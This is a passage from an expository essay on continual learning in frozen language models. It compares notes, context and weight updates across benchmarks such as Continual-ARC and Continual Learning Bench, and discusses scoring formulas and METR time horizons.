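If the new sentence contains another suspect word, the parties drop that one too. In the dispute about frozen models, they also have to drop "learn" and "acquire", because some critics apply those words only to changes in weights. The two sides can then describe what happens in the tile game. The model's play improves over forty moves, and the next day, without notes, it walks into the blue tile again. If they agree on this and every other such fact, their remaining disagreement is about how to use a word.

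Defenders and critics of frozen models usually disagree about some of these facts. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A defender would say that a written log solves the problem. A critic could answer that someone who looks after plants for a year also gets better at keeping unfamiliar plants alive, and that a log won't give the robot that skill. They are making different predictions about how much a system loses if nothing it picks up enters its weights, and about how far context, notes and retrieval (software that searches stored text for relevant passages) can make up for the loss.

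Chalmers adds that a verbal dispute can still have serious consequences, for example when a contract or law uses the word. A company that owes money once it builds a "generally intelligent" system has good reason to argue about what the phrase means, even though the argument will not affect how many of the plants survive.

### Scoring a sequence of tasks

An extension of Chollet's formula to a sequence of tasks cannot just apply it to each task separately, because that lowers the maximum score for a learner that remembers, as the example of the two games showed. Suppose two learners start with no knowledge of either of two tasks, and the second task shares half its solution with the first. The learner that remembers the first task starts the second with a P of 0.5 and needs an E of only 0.5, but it can score at most 0.5. The learner that has kept nothing starts the second task with a P of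 0, needs an E of 1 and can score up to 1. P + E equals 1 for both, so the first learner's saving in experience does not raise its score.

Setting the starting point at the system's creation solves this problem. Priors then include only what the system had before its first task, and whatever it receives in earlier tasks counts as experience. The formulas for P and E stay the same, except that L₀ is now the learner at its creation and E adds up every step of the learner's life so far.

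Both learners now have a P of 0. During the first task, both received half of what the second requires, which adds 0.5 to each learner's E. The learner that kept this half gets the other half from the second task, so its E is 1. The learner that forgot it has to get the whole solution from the second task, so its E is 1.5. GD depends only on the data and the initial learner, so it is the same for both if they see the same data. With GD at its maximum of 1, the learner that remembers scores 1 and the one that forgot scores about 0.67.

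The penalty for forgetting grows with the number of tasks. If ten tasks share the same half, a learner that forgets after each one has received that half nine times before the tenth task begins. Its E on the tenth task is 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, so it can score at most 0.18, while a learner that remembers can still score 1.

Because the dispute is about released models, a language model's "creation" here means its release, and everything it learned in pretraining counts as part of its priors. As in the original formula, a folder of notes can count as much as a change in the weights.

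An experiment can measure how much feedback a system needs on later tasks, with and without what it kept from earlier ones, though it cannot measure P and E directly.

### Notes and weight updates on the same puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind that scores notes and weight updates on the same scale. The experiment used 25 rules from ARC-AGI-1 and a program that generates new puzzles for each rule. Each rule came up eight times among 200 puzzles, often after a long gap and always with a new grid, so a system could not reuse an old answer.

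For each puzzle, the system saw an input grid and a label identifying the rule. It could submit an answer or request up to eight worked examples, and it lost one point for each example and each wrong answer. A system that gave eight wrong answers failed the puzzle and lost all 16 points. Chollet had suggested a similar design in 2019, in which the score was the amount of feedback the system used.

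After the 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze each system and gave it two tests. One had 100 new puzzles that used the 25 familiar rules, and the other had 100 puzzles with rules it had never met. They compared each system with a copy whose memory they wiped before every puzzle:

share saved = (points the wiped copy spent − points the system spent) / points the wiped copy spent

If the wiped copy spends 400 points and the system spends 300, the share saved is 0.25. The table gives results for two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

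| Model and what it kept | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, every example it had bought | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, a tested program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, notes by GLM, with expert guidance for both | 0.34 | Nothing measurable |
| Qwen, updated weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, its own notes | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| GLM, every example it had bought | 0.44 | −0.02 |
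| GLM, its own notes, with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Left to themselves, both models did worse with notes than with simple software that saved every example they bought and showed it again for free. This was partly because of what the models wrote and partly because of what the harness showed them. GLM wrote down a rule for every task, but its harness displayed only six notes per puzzle and selected them before the next task was revealed, so GLM saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a task returned. Another harness loaded its notes every time, but they contained general advice that made no difference.

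Expert guidance fixed most of this. When the models were instructed to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it, GLM saved 0.74 on familiar rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna saved between 0.62 and 0.72 in three harnesses. A model with fixed weights can therefore keep a skill for later use, but in this experiment the models mostly needed instructions on how to do so.

Notes produced no measurable savings on unseen rules, even with guidance. Good general notes could in principle have helped, because the unseen rules used the same kinds of basic operation as the familiar ones. This is good evidence for the critics' complaint that a note about red tiles helps with only one game.

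Updating Qwen's weights did help with unseen rules. As Qwen worked through the puzzles, GLM generated what it would have done in each situation Qwen reached. Between puzzles, training adjusted a small set of added weights to make Qwen imitate GLM. Qwen then solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unseen puzzles. Before training, it had solved 13 to 26 without the expert guidance and 22 to 33 with it. Part of the gain came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen did better without the harness, solving 31. But the trained model solved more than 31, so it had also become better at the puzzles. When the training used twice as many rules, the share saved on unseen rules rose to 0.40.

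Qwen achieved this with the help of a stronger teacher, and Lenton and colleagues failed to train it without one. The notes in the fourth row came from the same teacher, so the comparison between notes and weights is reasonably fair for Qwen. It may not hold for a frontier model, which might write more general notes and use them better. Lenton and colleagues did not update GLM's weights, and they used puzzles from the easiest version of ARC.

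### Memory in more realistic work

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on tasks closer to ordinary jobs, including forecasting sales, tracking radio signals and working in an unfamiliar codebase. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose tables have obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

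Here too, the researchers compared each system with a copy that started every question fresh. They reported the improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. If the fresh copy scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1 and the system with memory scores 0.4, the reported gain is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

| What the system kept | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its whole history in the context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
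| One long conversation in a coding agent, compacted when full | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes it wrote itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Memories that the program Mem0 extracted and retrieved | – | 20.2% |
| A playbook that the program ACE updated | – | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context beats using memory-management systems. That is broadly right, although Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are several points wide. But the full history is the only method that must eventually run out of room, so people with longer series of tasks would have to rely on notes even though these generally did worse. The sequences tested had only tens of questions, apart from the 90 radio scans.

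The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement and gained almost nothing in three of the six domains. Agents often kept a mistaken early belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted well while conditions stayed the same, but lost nearly all of its advantage at the start of each new phase. These models are older than the ones that mastered ARC-AGI-3, so the scores probably understate what frozen models can do now. The benchmark has not yet tested weight updates.

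Notes can also lower performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen coding model several families of repair tasks over 12 rounds. Storing each lesson with its own family of tasks raised average performance by 0.055 over keeping no new notes, and by 0.063 over keeping all notes in one shared memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than keeping no new notes, because lessons that helped with one kind of repair misled the model on others.

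Other results are more favourable. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent stored the verdicts and corrections it received after finishing its work. With Mistral Large as the model, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed collection of documents to search. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The stored lessons also helped a different model, whereas weight updates made for one network generally do not work in another.

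### What weight updates cost

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in a network with a single weight, which it multiplies by its input. If the right answer in the first task is three times the input, training brings the weight to 3. If the next task requires five times the input, further training brings the weight to 5, and the network now gets the first task wrong. A folder with one note per task would have kept both rules. Forgetting is not inevitable, since a larger network that also received the name of the task could hold both rules too, but training on the second task alone does not protect the first rule.

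The research that Lenton and colleagues review suggests that how much a model forgets depends on how it is trained. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts appears to cause less forgetting than training on fixed examples, yet one 2026 study still found severe forgetting over a long sequence of tasks. Another study found that when a model keeps rewriting its notes, they help at first and then get worse. In *Continual-ARC*, Qwen's updated weights still saved 0.57 on familiar rules at the end, so forgetting cannot have been severe, though 200 puzzles of one type is a mild test.

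A model may be able to update itself without a teacher or a conventional training run. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and graded answers, and a way to run itself. The model diagnosed its own failures, edited the weights directly, tried the edits on practice problems and submitted only the ones that worked. One edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, and over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rose. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

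This weakens the assumption that lasting improvement needs either a developer or a folder of notes. An edit to the weights also takes up no room in the context, whereas a model has to reread its notes each time it uses them. But a model can become more accurate on one kind of problem and less accurate on others, so a full test would also check the abilities that the model was not trying to improve.

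Some products for narrower work do adapt after installation. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes a continual-learning feature from MVTec that adapts industrial image-recognition software to changing production lines. A factory can check such a system against a known set of parts, but a general-purpose language model has far more abilities that would need checking after every change.

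### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

If retention between tasks is so weak, it may seem surprising that frozen models can do long pieces of work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which one can write as

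probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the model completes a third of tasks twice as long as its horizon.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

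The 27 hours measure the task's difficulty, and the model may work for less time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The number is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of growth hardly depends on the details of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

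Even 12 hours would be strong evidence of retention within a task. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A model that lost track of its earlier attempts would do badly. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. So context, compaction and notes must preserve enough for a model to finish long, connected work at least half the time.

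Time horizons provide almost no evidence about whether a model retains what it learns from one task to the next. METR runs each model several times on each task, and the runs are independent, so nothing learned in one run can help in another. The tasks are also self-contained, and METR compares the model with someone who has little or no background in the project, such as a new employee or a freelancer. If a newcomer needs 27 hours for a repair and an experienced colleague needs five, a model that completes the repair is credited with a 27-hour task. The comparison leaves out the colleague's advantage, which comes from retaining what they learned on the project.

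The same update included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. Lack of retention may explain this, since METR's researchers know what makes an evaluation useful from years of building them. But the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires no experience of working at METR. Another possible explanation is that judgment is harder to train because a computer cannot check it.

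To measure retention on long tasks, researchers would have to give an agent several in a row and compare it with a copy whose memory they wipe each time. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) does this for machine-learning research. In each task, an agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures how the agent's earlier work affects its starting point on the next task, what it explores and the quality of its final solution. A version with day-long projects in a single codebase would show whether a frozen model with notes can progress from working like a newcomer to working like an experienced colleague.
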